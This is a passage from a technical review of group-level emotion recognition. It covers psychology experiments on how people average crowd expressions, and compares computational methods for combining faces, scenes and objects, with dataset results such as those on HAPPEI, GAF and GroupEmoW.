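A survey like this is weak evidence about how much each attribute counts. People can say that they noticed the smiles and the nice garden, but they may not know how much the garden affected their rating. Experiments that control the faces give a better idea.

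### Do people average faces?

In many such experiments, people do something close to averaging. Psychologists call this ensemble coding, which means quickly summarizing a set of similar things, for example by judging the average size of a group of circles. The psychologists Haberman and Whitney applied the idea to emotion in 2007 and 2009. They showed viewers sets of pictures of one person's face at four strengths of an emotion and asked about the average expression. Viewers did well, and did no worse as the sets grew. In studies of this kind, viewers often can't say which individual faces they saw, even when they judge the average correctly.

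The design made large sets easier than they sound because the faces, however many there were, showed only four different expressions. A viewer who saw a few faces had seen most of the variety. In a real crowd, expressions vary more and the faces belong to different people.

Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues (2021), in *The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect*, found that people's reports of the average are biased. They ran three experiments with 50 people each and 150 trials per person. In the first, an array of one to twelve faces appeared for one second. All the faces were of the same man, with expressions taken from a 50-step scale from neutral to very angry or from neutral to very happy. Participants then moved the mouse to change the expression of a single neutral face until it matched the average of the array.

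They overestimated the average by 2.87 points, or about 6% of the scale. The overestimate grew with the number of faces and was slightly larger for anger than for happiness.

The next experiment added viewing times of 1.4 and 1.8 seconds to test whether one second was too short to see everyone. The overestimate was 2.39 points overall, and it was larger at 1.8 seconds than at one second.

The last experiment tracked participants' eyes while they viewed arrays of twelve faces, of which they looked at about three. Stronger expressions did not attract more first looks, but people looked at them longer once they had found them, and those who looked longest at strong expressions overestimated most. Goldenberg and colleagues calculated an average of only the faces each person had looked at, weighted by looking time. This average correlated with the person's estimates at 0.45, compared with about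 0.25 for the true average of all twelve faces (the paper prints both 0.26 and 0.22).

The low correlation with the true average is probably partly due to the design. The average of twelve randomly drawn faces changes little from one array to the next, so there is little variation for people's estimates to track. The overestimate was only 0.73 points in this experiment, and the difference between anger and happiness disappeared. Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that the eye-tracking equipment may have changed how people looked at the faces.

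For group emotion recognition, the most important limit of these experiments is that they never mixed happy and angry faces. The omission had a good reason, since a viewer who looked only at one furious face and one beaming one might get close to the true average by luck. But as a result, the experiments don't show how people summarise a divided group.

### Does the bias hold up outside the laboratory?

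The idea that a group's emotion is the average of its members' emotions holds up in part, judging by a study of news photographs. *Angry Crowd Bias in the News*, a conference abstract, reports on 1,972 pictures of crowds and individuals from seven news sources. In the study, 248 people rated the anger or happiness visible in vertical slices of each picture, and 265 others rated whole pictures after seeing them for one second. Compared with the slice ratings, viewers overestimated the anger of crowds more than the anger of individuals, but they did not overestimate the happiness of crowds. If the slice ratings stand in for the members and the whole-picture ratings for the group, the group looked angrier than its members but about as happy.

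*Stay calm in crowds* challenges the explanation that people overestimate a crowd's average emotion because strong faces hold their attention. Its participants underestimated how many faces in a crowd were emotional, and a further experiment with different instructions found the same. The paper suggests that people may suppress attention to emotional faces to limit their own emotional response. Counting and averaging are different tasks, so the overestimate of the average can still be real, but it is less certain that attention causes it.

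Other experiments show that people perceive more than a group's average. Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018) found in nine studies that viewers quickly and accurately perceive how much the members of a group vary in race, gender and dominance. So they can probably also see when half a group is laughing and half is not, although these studies did not test that. Goldenberg, Sweeny and colleagues (2020) designed a task to test how the mean and variance of a group's emotions affect whether people see it as their own group.

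Viewers also use the background. The abstract *Beyond Faces* describes an experiment in which ten participants judged crowds pasted onto positive, negative or neutral scenes. Both the faces and the scene affected their answers. The sample was small, but the result agrees with what Dhall's participants said about pleasant scenes.

### What the labels contain

Viewers roughly average the faces in a group. They base their estimate mostly on a few faces, give strong expressions extra weight, and are influenced by the scene. Averaging the scores of all the faces equally is a fair first approximation of this process, and the small errors on HAPPEI are consistent with that.

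The bias towards strong expressions causes trouble when it varies from picture to picture. If annotators rated every group 6% too high, a system could learn to add 6% to the average, which would then work as well as before. But a group of mostly neutral people with two beaming faces may get the label "positive" because those two held the annotators' attention. A majority vote doesn't remove the problem, since it cancels out the quirks of individual annotators but keeps any bias they share.

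A system that gives more weight to faces with strong expressions would then match the labels better but describe the members' actual average emotion less accurately. The same applies to newer systems with learned attention weights, which can pick up whatever annotators tend to favour.

The labels probably stray further from the average as groups get larger. HAPPEI's pictures have about four faces each, so an annotator who looks at three has seen most of the group. The overestimate in Goldenberg's experiments was also smaller for small sets. In a photograph of a stadium, three faces are a tiny fraction of the crowd, so two annotators could easily look at different people and choose different labels.

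## Groups of any size, from three people to a crowd

Variation in group size creates a more basic difficulty for software than for annotators. An ordinary classifier multiplies its inputs by a fixed set of learned weights, so it needs the same number of inputs every time. If a network represents each face with 512 numbers, a photograph of three people gives 1,536 numbers and a photograph of nine gives 4,608, and the same classifier cannot take both. Huang and colleagues call this the "Unequal Sample Size Problem" in their 2018 work on group happiness.

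Group members also have no natural order. A face detector lists faces in the order it searches the picture. Nine faces can be listed in 362,880 different orders, and the system should predict the same group emotion for all of them.

Averaging one happiness score per face avoids both difficulties, but it discards nearly everything else about each member. Researchers have tried many ways to keep more of that information.

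### Empty places and pooled numbers

A system can be designed to handle only groups of a fixed size. *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* reports that an early system by Mou and colleagues did this. Padding lets such a system handle smaller groups too. The designer picks a maximum size, say ten people, and fills any unused places with zeros.

The software then needs a marker for the empty places. Without one, it could count them as people with a valence of 0, so two people with a valence of +1 would average 0.2 over ten places. Padding with a marker would suit GroupEmoW, whose pictures show two to nine people. For a stadium crowd, the designer would have to discard almost everyone or allow for thousands of places that are empty in most pictures. The order of the faces also remains a problem, because the classifier learns separate weights for each place.

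Pooling discards the order of the faces. In a table with a row for each face and a column for each of the 512 numbers, it reduces every column to its mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. This gives 2,048 numbers, whether the group is a family of three or a crowd of three hundred. A survey by Huang and colleagues describes a video system by Liu and colleagues that pools faces in all four ways.

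Because pooling treats each column separately, it discards information about which features occurred together. Suppose one column records smiling and another records tears. In one group, one member smiles while crying and the other's face is blank. In another group, one member smiles and the other cries. Each column contains a 1 and a 0 in both groups, so all eight pooled numbers are identical.

A network can learn an additional feature for smiling and crying at once, which would separate the two groups. But it will only learn this if the distinction helps it predict the training labels, which may not be the case when the labels have only three classes.

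### Describing the faces by their patches

Fisher vectors and VLAD (vector of locally aggregated descriptors) keep far more than four numbers per feature. The patch-based method in *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework*, mentioned earlier, is a version of the Fisher vector. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts every training face into 256 small patches and describes the texture of each patch with 256 numbers.
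2. It sorts these patches into 180 typical kinds, each with a centre and a usual spread.
3. For a new picture, it takes the patches of all the faces together and works out how strongly each patch belongs to each kind.
4. For every kind, it records how far the patches lie from the centre on average, and how their spread differs from the usual one.

Leaving out a constant, the average distance in step 4 is

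distance for kind *k* = (1/*N*) × sum over patches of [membership in *k* × (patch − centre of *k*) / spread of *k*]

where *N* is the number of patches in the picture. The final description has 2 × 180 × 256 = 92,160 numbers whatever the size of the group.

VLAD records only the differences from the centres and leaves out the spread. Its mean absolute error on HAPPEI was 0.638, well above the Fisher version's 0.519. The Fisher figure is probably slightly too low, because the researchers tried many settings on HAPPEI and kept the best.

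All the patches go into one pool, so the description loses which mouth belongs with which eyes. A polite smile, with a raised mouth and unmoved eyes, could look the same as a mixture of other people's features. Dividing by *N* also removes information about the size of the group.

### Taking the faces one at a time

A recurrent network updates a fixed-length memory after each face, and the memory after the last face describes the group. The usual version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep and what to overwrite. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues were the first to combine an LSTM with a face network for this task, and they weighted each face by its size and its distance from others.

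Networks of this kind were designed for speech and text, where order affects meaning. The faces in a photograph have no natural order, so a designer has to choose one, and a different order can change the network's output. Sorting faces from largest to smallest is sensible, but two faces of nearly equal size may swap places when someone leans forward.

Alignment kernels also need an order, but they never build a description of the group. A kernel measures the similarity between two examples. Huang and colleagues predict with support vector regression, which needs only these similarities. It compares a new picture with the training pictures and adds up the results, using learned weights. A picture of three people can therefore be compared directly with a picture of nine, provided there is a rule for measuring their similarity.

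Their rule treats each picture as a list of faces. An alignment goes through two lists from beginning to end and pairs up faces on the way. At each step it moves forward by one face in either list or in both, so every face appears in at least one pair. The similarity of the two pictures is then

similarity = sum over all alignments of [product over the pairs of exp(−difference between the two faces)]

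A group of three faces can be aligned with a group of nine in 145 ways. Using all of these alignments makes the result less sensitive to a single chance match than using only the best one.

A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two faces with the same expression and 0.1 for a happy face and a sad one. If the happy face is listed before the sad one in both pictures, there are three alignments, worth 1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. If the sad face is listed first in the second picture, each alignment is worth 0.01 and the total is 0.03, so the software would treat the same two people as a very different group.

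Huang and colleagues therefore sort the faces by the weights described earlier, which depend mostly on size. Sorting reduced the error on HAPPEI from 0.549 to 0.526 with face descriptions from a neural network. It helped with all five kinds of face description they tried, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The next table compares these results with the plain average. All errors come from the same four-round test as before, but the methods did not all use the same face descriptions.

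| Method | How it handles different numbers of faces | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| VLAD | Pools all patches | 0.638 |
| Plain average | Averages one score per face | 0.562 |
| LSTM | Processes faces in sorted order | 0.527 |
| Alignment kernel | Compares sorted lists | 0.526 |
| Fisher-style vector | Pools all patches, with their spread | 0.519 |
| Two alignment kernels combined | Compares sorted lists, using two face descriptions | 0.508 |

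The best result is about 10% below the plain average. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between their kernel and the LSTM, or between the combined kernels and the best earlier methods. HAPPEI is also a weak test of group size because each picture shows only a few faces.

The kernel becomes slow to compute with more data because it compares pictures in pairs. With the richest face descriptions, one comparison took about 3.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, comparing all 1,500 training images with one another would take about an hour, and comparing the 9,815 training images of GAF 3.0 would take about 44 hours. *Analyzing group-level emotion with global alignment kernel based approach* (Huang, Dhall and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from happiness scores to classes of group emotion.

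### Letting the network choose the weights

Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the face descriptions, and the network learns the weights. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *An Attention Model for group-level emotion recognition*, argue that some faces confuse the reading, such as a person crying with laughter, and that a network can learn to give them little weight. Their network gives each face a score and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

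weight of face *i* = exp(score *i*) / [exp(score 1) + … + exp(score *n*)]

group description = sum over faces of [weight *i* × description *i*]

In this invented example, the description is just one number, the face's valence.

| Face | Valence | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing | +1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Calm | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Upset | −1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The weighted valence is about 0.58, while the plain average is 0. A fourth face would add another term to each sum, and the order of the faces does not affect the result.

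The result is still an average, so it loses the group's size and the spread among its members. Each face's weight also tends to shrink as the group grows. A face with a score of 2 gets 71% of the weight when there are three other faces that score 0, but only 20% when there are twenty-nine. A network trained on small groups could therefore give a striking face much less influence in a crowd than in a small group.

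Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of weighting the faces in GAF images. The first compares a face's description with a description of the whole picture, so that a face counts for more when it matches the scene. The second does the same with a compressed version of the scene description. The third, which uses only the face itself, did best, with 74.4% accuracy on 3,346 validation images, compared with 73.0% when all faces had equal weight. On another 1,000 images, it reached 75.0% against 73.9%, a difference of 11 images that chance alone could produce.

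Attention seems to help, but only by a point or two. Scoring faces by how well they match the scene also risks discounting the one miserable guest at a wedding, whose face matches least.

### Faces that are blurred or hidden

A face may deserve less weight because the software cannot read it. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Robust Group-level Emotion Recognition via Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, weight each face by an estimate of its reliability.

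Most networks describe a face with a single list of numbers. This network replaces each number with a bell curve, whose centre describes the face and whose width represents the uncertainty. A face half hidden behind a hat should therefore have wide curves. The software draws 15 random samples from the curves and averages them to get the face's description. It also combines the widths, mixed with random noise, into one uncertainty score per face.

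The formula for the weights reduces to

weight = highest score in the picture + lowest score in the picture − the face's own score

If three faces have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, their weights are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so the least certain face gets 12% of the total weight instead of a third.

These weights depend only on how faces compare within one picture. If every face is equally blurred, they all get the same weight, and the method becomes a plain average of bad readings.

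A separate filter removes the worst faces beforehand. It runs each face through several random parts of a face recognition network and discards the face if the resulting descriptions disagree too much. Zhu and colleagues tested both parts of their method on the validation images of GAF 2.0, using only the faces. Their main measure is average recall, the mean of the accuracies on each class.

| Version | Average recall |
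|---|---|
| Neither part | 68.8% |
| Filter only | 69.8% |
| Uncertainty only | 75.0% |
| Both | 75.8% |

The uncertainty part clearly accounts for most of the improvement, but it is less clear that lowering the weight of unreliable faces is the reason. A training penalty that pushes more and less reliable faces to have different weights raised average recall by only 0.6 points. Another penalty, which stops the network from shrinking its curves back into points, added 2.0 points. Adding random noise during training often helps networks with little data, whatever the weights are. Zhu and colleagues did not test the random sampling with equal weights, which would have separated the effect of the noise from that of the weighting.

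They also hand-picked about 40% of the validation images, all with hidden faces. On these, the full system, which also uses objects and the scene, fell from 79.5% to 74.0%. ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 73.4% to 67.4%. The full system scored higher on both sets, but hidden faces lowered its score by nearly as much.

Zhu and colleagues reached 61.2% on the 250 images of MultiEmoVA, compared with the 54.4% and 40.0% they list for the alignment kernels and the original system by Mou and colleagues, respectively. This is the largest gain in this line of work, though the dataset is very small.

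People sometimes hide their faces because of what they feel. A mourner with her face in her hands is very hard for software to read, so any method that favors clear faces will give her the least weight. In such a picture, this weighting makes the group average more precise but less accurate.

### When a face is a few pixels wide

All these methods start from the faces that a detector finds, and detectors normally miss some faces in a crowd. *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* left out 87 of the 504 images in the first version of GAF because the face detector failed on them.

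Quach, Le and colleagues (2018) studied how to combine the faces in crowd videos. They collected the GECV videos, each 10 to 20 seconds long, using search terms such as "parade", "funeral" and "stadium". They define a crowd as more than two people, but their conclusion describes the videos as having twenty or more people in each frame, so it is not entirely clear what they count as a crowd.

Quach and colleagues' system finds the faces in a frame, resizes each to 112 by 112 pixels and describes it with a small network. A second network proposes regions that contain clusters of faces, so the system can also label parts of a crowd separately. For each cluster, the system stacks the descriptions into a grid and passes it through ten reversible transformations. Because they are reversible, the software can calculate exactly how probable a grid is. Training shapes the transformations so that grids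 from positive, neutral and negative groups fall under three different bell curves, and a new group gets the label of the curve it fits best. The team calls the method "non-volume preserving" fusion because the transformations may stretch or squeeze the space of possible grids.

The transformations slide small filters across the grid, so they can detect combinations of faces that an average would lose. Their output also depends on which faces are next to each other in the stack, so the order of the faces matters again.

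Quach and colleagues tested their method on the 2018 EmotiW contest images. It reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for averaging the face scores and 72.9% for joining the descriptions end to end. But the figures for the separate classes are inconsistent. The paper lists 84% on neutral, 88% on positive and 82% on negative pictures, which would average 85%, but it reports an average recall of 74%. That average fits only if accuracy on negative pictures was about 50%, and Zhu and colleagues list 53% for this method. Plain averaging was right on 72% of negative pictures. So the new method was probably much better than averaging on neutral groups and much worse on negative ones, with an average recall less than a point higher.

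The contest images are also photographs of ordinary groups, so we can learn little about crowds from them. On the crowd videos, Quach and colleagues compared methods of linking frames, but not methods of combining faces. Their own method classified 71.0% of the 62 test videos correctly and an LSTM 69.4%, a difference of one video.

The larger difficulty is resolution. For the single-face subset of GECV, Quach and colleagues kept only faces of at least 100 by 100 pixels. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has room for at most 84 faces of that size. A face in a stadium crowd may be 10 pixels wide, and enlarging it to 112 by 112 pixels adds no information about the person's expression. Combining many such faces helps if the errors are independent, but if the network classifies every blurred face as neutral, the combined result will also be neutral.

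Processing every face is also slow. The system needs about 4 milliseconds to describe a face, so a hundred faces take 0.4 seconds per frame. Quach and colleagues report about 50 seconds of computing for a 10-second video.

*LG-GER* (Khan, Li and Tong, 2026) divides every picture into the same number of squares, whatever the size of the group, so it does not need to count people. During training, a large model that handles both pictures and text (Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash) marks the faces, gestures, objects and signs that carry emotion, and a smaller network learns to recognise them. After training, only the smaller network runs. It shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, divides it into 256 squares, describes each square and averages the descriptions.

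With the marked regions, the network reached 84.1% on the validation images of GAF 3.0, the highest result so far, and 92.4% on GroupEmoW, second to the BridgeFormer system's 94.8%. The same network scored 83.1% on GAF 3.0 without the marked regions, so most of its accuracy comes from its general training on pictures and captions.

LG-GER still uses mean pooling, but over squares instead of people. A person close to the camera may fill thirty squares while someone at the back shares one with three neighbours, so large faces count for more even though no one set a weight. Shrinking the picture also lowers the resolution, so a face that takes up 2% of the picture's width ends up about five pixels wide. Shamsi and colleagues got a fixed size in a similar way, by drawing each face as a coloured blob on a blank picture, but the blobs would overlap in a dense crowd.

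Khan and colleagues include a case where LG-GER fails, a crowd with mixed expressions that annotators had labelled neutral. The network without the marked regions attended to the whole picture and classified it correctly. LG-GER focused on one person in the middle, whose expression was ambiguous but leaned towards unhappy, and classified the image as negative. Picking out the most telling face works well for four friends at a table but poorly for a crowd, where somebody nearly always looks unhappy.

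Systems can also analyze motion and sound without counting faces. One video system in the survey by Huang and colleagues uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Another, by Augusma and colleagues, converts the soundtrack into a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and a network processes that picture together with the video. For clips of a fixed length, the sound picture is the same size however many voices there are.

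These signals should indicate arousal better than valence. A crowd jumping after a goal and a crowd surging at a barrier may move in similar ways, and a roar can express delight or fury. Just as a large face at the front can dominate an image, three people next to the microphone can drown out three thousand.

### Does accuracy fall as groups grow?

There is almost no published evidence on how group size affects accuracy. Gupta, Zhu, Quach, Khan and their colleagues all report accuracy by class, but none of them report it by number of people. The common claim that emotion is harder to recognize in large groups is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument.

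*Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) has the only design of this kind among the works covered here. It uses the YouTube clips in VGAF, which are not labelled with the number of people who appear, so a face detector counts the faces in every frame and the average is used as the group size. Of the 766 validation videos, 502 average fewer than five faces and are classed as small groups, and the other 264 are classed as large.

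Under this split, five people around a table are a "large" group, so the comparison is weak evidence about crowds. A march filmed from behind, with hundreds of people but only two visible faces, would count as small. With so few videos, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A better test would have people count the members of each group, then sort the groups into several size bands, such as 3 to 5, 6 to 15, 16 to 50 and more than 50 people. Researchers could also hide random members in pictures of large groups and see how the system's prediction changes as fewer faces are visible. That would separate the effect of size from the effect of the event, since large groups tend to attend different events from small ones.

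### People who come and go

In a video, the members of a group can change from one frame to the next. If two members have a valence of +1 and two have −1, the average is 0. It rises to 0.33 if one unhappy member leaves, and to 1 if both do. The group then appears delighted, although nobody's emotion has changed. Departures are also not random, since the people who leave a tense meeting are often the angriest.

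Face detection software detects far more arrivals and departures than there are. When a group member looks down at a phone, the detector loses their face and finds it again a second later. Methods that sort the faces have another problem, because a newcomer close to the camera moves everyone else down one place.

A memory across frames softens these jumps. Quach and colleagues use one of the form

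new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × current reading

where the network chooses *z*, between 0 and 1, for each frame. If *z* stayed at 0.2 (an invented value) and both unhappy members left, the output would take five frames to climb from 0 to 0.67. This hides a brief gap in detection, but it only delays the error when people really leave.

Software has to follow each person from frame to frame to tell a change of mood from a change in who is in the group. Quach and colleagues mention an earlier crowd system, by Favaretto and colleagues, that tracked individuals. The system Quach and colleagues built carries forward only the combined reading, which doesn't show who was there. Even without tracking, a system could report the number of faces next to the emotion. A sudden rise in happiness would then at least look suspicious if the number of faces had also dropped from twelve to seven.

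## The setting and the relations between members

When software cannot read a group's faces, the setting can still provide a clue, as the cake did in the wedding photograph. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Image Understanding Based on Multiple Cues* (Guo, Polanía and colleagues, 2019), the teams that won the EmotiW contest in 2017 and 2018 both used such clues alongside faces.

### Scene, objects, bodies and sound

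Systems usually process each kind of evidence in a separate network, which researchers call a stream.

A scene stream turns the whole picture into one list of numbers. Researchers normally start with a network already trained to recognise objects in a large photo collection and train it further on pictures of groups. The whole picture includes the people, so a scene stream can also learn from their faces, which complicates nearly every comparison in this section.

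An object stream uses a detector to mark regions such as balloons or signs, then describes each region. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of demonstrators, many of whom are posing for the camera. The faces could come from any group photo, and the posters are the main clue to why people are there. But the detector marks whatever stands out, and in another of their pictures it picks out a bouquet and the grass as well as people.

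To analyse bodies, some systems crop each person's head and shoulders. Others use a program that locates joints and facial landmarks, then draw these as stick figures on a blank background. The drawings remove clothes, scenery and most facial detail but keep posture and layout. A network given only these drawings classified 64.4% of GAF validation images correctly, compared with 68.2% for a network given the whole pictures and about 40% for always answering "positive". Posture and layout evidently contain much of the information.

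Sound matters most when a picture is ambiguous. The survey by Huang and colleagues mentions pitch, speech rate and duration as cues for telling an argument from a discussion, since the two can look alike on camera. Sound is a bottom-up cue if the system separates the voices and a top-down cue if it analyzes them mixed together. Some video systems use only signals from the whole scene, not from individual people.

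### Joining the streams

The simplest way to combine streams is at the score level, where each stream produces its own probabilities and the system takes a weighted average. This invented example has smiling people at a protest:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face stream | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Scene stream | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Faces 60%, scene 40% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

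A small change in the weights switches the label from negative to positive. Many systems use the same weights for every picture. The uncertainty-based system by Zhu and colleagues gives more weight to the stream with the stronger prediction for each picture. They report on their web page, *group level affective analysis*, that this raised average recall on GAF 2.0 by 2.4 points over fixed weights. *Regional Attention Networks with Context-Aware Fusion for Group Emotion Recognition* (Khan et al., 2021) estimates the weights from the image context. Neither method guarantees that the more confident stream is right. A scene stream will probably be very confident that a wedding is positive, even if the guests are quarrelling.

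Feature-level fusion combines the features from each stream before classifying them. A network can then learn that a smile next to a coffin means something different from a smile next to a cake, which a fixed weighted average of scores can't express. But the network has more to learn, often from only a few thousand pictures.

The survey describes a system by Fujii and colleagues that first uses faces to separate positive groups from all others, then adds objects and the scene to tell neutral groups from negative ones. This order makes sense because smiles are easy to spot, while a solemn face may belong to a bored delegate or a mourner.

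### A graph of faces, objects and scene

Guo and colleagues built a graph neural network so that information could pass between the streams before the decision. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. Here each detected face, each marked object and the whole picture is a node, and every node is linked to every other.

The network works in four steps:

1. It converts each node's description to a list of 128 numbers, called the node's state. The raw descriptions have different lengths (2,048 numbers for an object and 1,024 for the whole picture), so each type of node has its own learned conversion.
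2. Each node collects a message from all the others.
3. Each node updates its state using the message. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 four times.
4. Each node votes for positive, neutral or negative, and the majority decides. This last step is the read-out.

The formulas for steps 2 and 3 are

message to node *a* = sum over all other nodes *b* of [*W*(type of *b*) × state of *b*]

new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate state

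*W* is a learned table of weights, with separate tables for faces, objects and whole pictures. The network computes the candidate state from the message and the old state. It also computes *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to replace.

Take a picture with two smiling faces and a protest scene, and let each state be a single number for valence. Suppose the weight is 0.2 for messages from faces and 0.8 for messages from the scene, the candidate state is simply the message, and *z* is 0.5. (All these values are invented.)

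| Node | Start | Message | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | +0.40 | 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × (−0.90) = −0.64 | −0.12 |
| Face B | +0.40 | −0.64 | −0.12 |
| Scene | −0.90 | 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.40 = +0.16 | −0.37 |

If a node votes negative below −0.1 and positive above +0.1, the vote at the start is two to one for positive. After one round it is three to zero for negative, because the scene, the only negative node at the start, turned the other two negative.

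The word "relations" can mislead here, because the network applies the same weights to a message from any face, and each face receives the sum of the messages from all the others. Nothing marks two people as a couple or as strangers unless it shows in their own descriptions. If everyone in the room changed places, the face nodes would exchange the same messages. The network therefore can't distinguish two couples who have quarrelled with each other from two couples who are each split. A mean and a spread also fail in this case.

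Guo and colleagues tested the network on GroupEmoW, which they built. Five annotators labelled each picture, and the team threw out any picture without a consensus, which probably helps to explain why every system scores higher on this dataset than on GAF. (The survey by Huang and colleagues gives the group size in GroupEmoW as two to nine people, but this can't be right, because about 15% of the training pictures have 16 or more detected faces.) The team ran each version ten times and reported average accuracy on the 1,589 test pictures:

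| Evidence | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Ordinary image network | 81.2% |
| Faces | Average of the face scores | 82.3% |
| Faces | Graph network | 84.7% |
| Faces | Recurrent network | 85.3% |
| Objects | Graph network | 85.7% |
| Faces and objects | Graph network | 89.1% |
| Faces, objects and whole picture | Graph network | 89.1% |

With faces alone, the graph network did slightly worse than a recurrent network that takes the faces one at a time. On GAF, the graph network and two kinds of recurrent network all scored 75.0% or 75.1%. Passing messages between faces therefore did no better than simpler methods. The improvement came from combining faces with objects, which added about four points on GroupEmoW and three on GAF. Adding the whole picture and the stick figures raised the GAF score only from 77.8% to 78.2%.

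*ConGNN* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses three graphs. One links the faces, another links the objects with the scene, and the third links everything. The streams can conflict, as when cheerful faces appear in a neutral scene, which the researchers call emotion bias. A penalty during training pushes the streams towards a consistent answer.

Wang and colleagues report that ConGNN achieves relative gains of 3.35% on GroupEmoW and 4.32% on SiteGroEmo, their own collection of tourist scenes. The gain on GroupEmoW depends on which model ConGNN is compared with. A later comparison puts ConGNN at 85.6% on that dataset and lists Guo's graph network three times, at 82.4%, 84.6% and 89.9%. ConGNN scores above the first two figures but below the third, which matches Guo's own best run.

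The penalty also has a drawback for anyone interested in the members' own emotions. If the label is negative and the people are smiling, pushing the streams to agree may train the face stream to treat those smiles as negative. That improves the match with the label, but it may hide a conflict between the faces and the setting, which can be the most interesting fact about a group.

### The most important person

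Xie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Most Important Person-guided Dual-branch Cross-Patch Attention for Group Affect Recognition*, go the other way and pick out a single member. They take the idea from psychology, where researchers have found that a leader's mood can influence the mood of the group. Their system works as follows:

1. An existing program called POINT, which learned from pictures of events how to find the most important person, selects one person, and the system crops that person out.
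2. The system cuts both the crop and the whole picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each image also gets one extra list that gathers a summary.
3. It ranks the patches by how closely they match the summary and usually keeps the top half.
4. Each remaining patch takes a weighted average of all the patches in the other image, with more weight on those most similar to it. The system does this three times.
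5. A final layer combines the two summaries and outputs the label.

In a preliminary test on GroupEmoW, Xie and colleagues gave a simpler network the whole picture plus a selection of faces. The selection made a large difference:

| Whole picture plus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random face | 82.3% |
| All faces | 85.0% |
| Three random faces | 85.5% |
| Three most important people | 87.5% |
| Most important person | 88.9% |

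They conclude that using one well-chosen person's face works better than using everyone's, mainly because crowded pictures contain many blurred faces, which make the network less accurate. They did find that average face quality falls as the number of faces rises. But the same network scored 88.5% with the whole picture and no separate face. Adding the most important person's face raised the score by 0.4 points, or about six test pictures, while every other selection lowered it. The table is therefore better evidence that badly chosen faces lower accuracy than that the most important person's face raises it much. The complete system reached 89.6%, or 90.5% with a larger network.

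"Important" may also not mean what the psychologists meant. POINT finds the person who looks central to the event, such as the bride at a wedding, but a single photograph can't show whether that person influences anyone's mood. Choosing one person is also just a weighted average in which that person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0.

KR-HRI, also described on *group level affective analysis*, learns to select a few "key individuals" whose emotion best represents the group, instead of relying on a preset definition of importance. The scene guides the selection, so the system can ignore, for example, a smiling bystander in a sombre crowd. It reached 81.2% on GAF 3.0 using faces, objects and scene. This makes sense if the bystander is a passer-by, but if she belongs to the group, the system has ignored a member because her emotion differs from the others'.

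Analysing only a few people in a group does not always improve predictions. Ghosh, Dhall and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Prediction of Group Cohesiveness in Images*, predicted how closely bonded a group looks, on a scale from 0 to 3. On 500 images, the mean squared error was higher with only the three largest faces (1.27) than with all the faces (1.12).

### Faces, the whole picture, or both

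Comparing a face system from one laboratory with a scene system from another reveals little because the networks and training differ. Three studies each tested both kinds of evidence. The figures are accuracies, except those for HAPPEI, which are errors, so lower is better.

| Study and data | People only | Whole picture only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People*, HAPPEI | 0.519 | 0.717 | 0.492 |
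| The same, first version of GAF | 58.3% | 42.2% | 66.7% (with upper bodies) |
| Guo and colleagues, GroupEmoW | 84.7% | 81.2% | 89.1% (with objects) |
| Guo and colleagues, GAF | 75.0% | 68.2% | 78.0% (with objects) |
| Xie and colleagues, GroupEmoW | 80.1% (one person) | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, GAF 3.0 | 68.0% (one person) | 75.6% | 77.3% |

The combination performed best in every comparison, and in most rows its lead was larger than chance would explain. Faces outperformed the whole picture in the first two studies. The whole picture did better in the study by Xie and colleagues, which used only one person for the "people" input and a stronger network for the picture.

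The HAPPEI result is weaker than it looks. Scene alone (error 0.717) and upper bodies alone (0.696) both did worse than always answering 3, which gives an error of about 0.66. *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* tried three ways of combining the streams. Adding the upper bodies to the faces reduced the error with all three, but adding the scene to the faces reduced it with only one and slightly increased it with the other two. Since HAPPEI has no unhappy groups, the setting can at most help to distinguish levels of happiness in this dataset.

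The 66.7% on GAF comes from only 204 test pictures, and the researchers had removed the pictures in which their software found no faces. A scene stream should help most with those pictures, so the test may well understate its value.

None of these comparisons isolates the setting, because the "whole picture" contains the faces and Guo's objects include people. An improvement from adding them could come from the posters on the wall, from processing the same faces again at another scale, or from bodies that the face detector missed. The table does show that detected faces alone leave out some information that helps predict the label.

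### Adding the meaning of emotion words

The labels are another possible source of knowledge. An ordinary classifier treats "positive", "neutral" and "negative" as classes 1, 2 and 3, without using their meanings. *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* describes a system that also learns what the labels mean.

For visual input, the system extracts features of the faces, the objects and the scene. It describes the scene at several scales, from the whole layout to finer detail. At each scale, the scene influences how the system combines the face features. The system then takes a weighted sum of the results across scales, and another network merges this sum with the object features.

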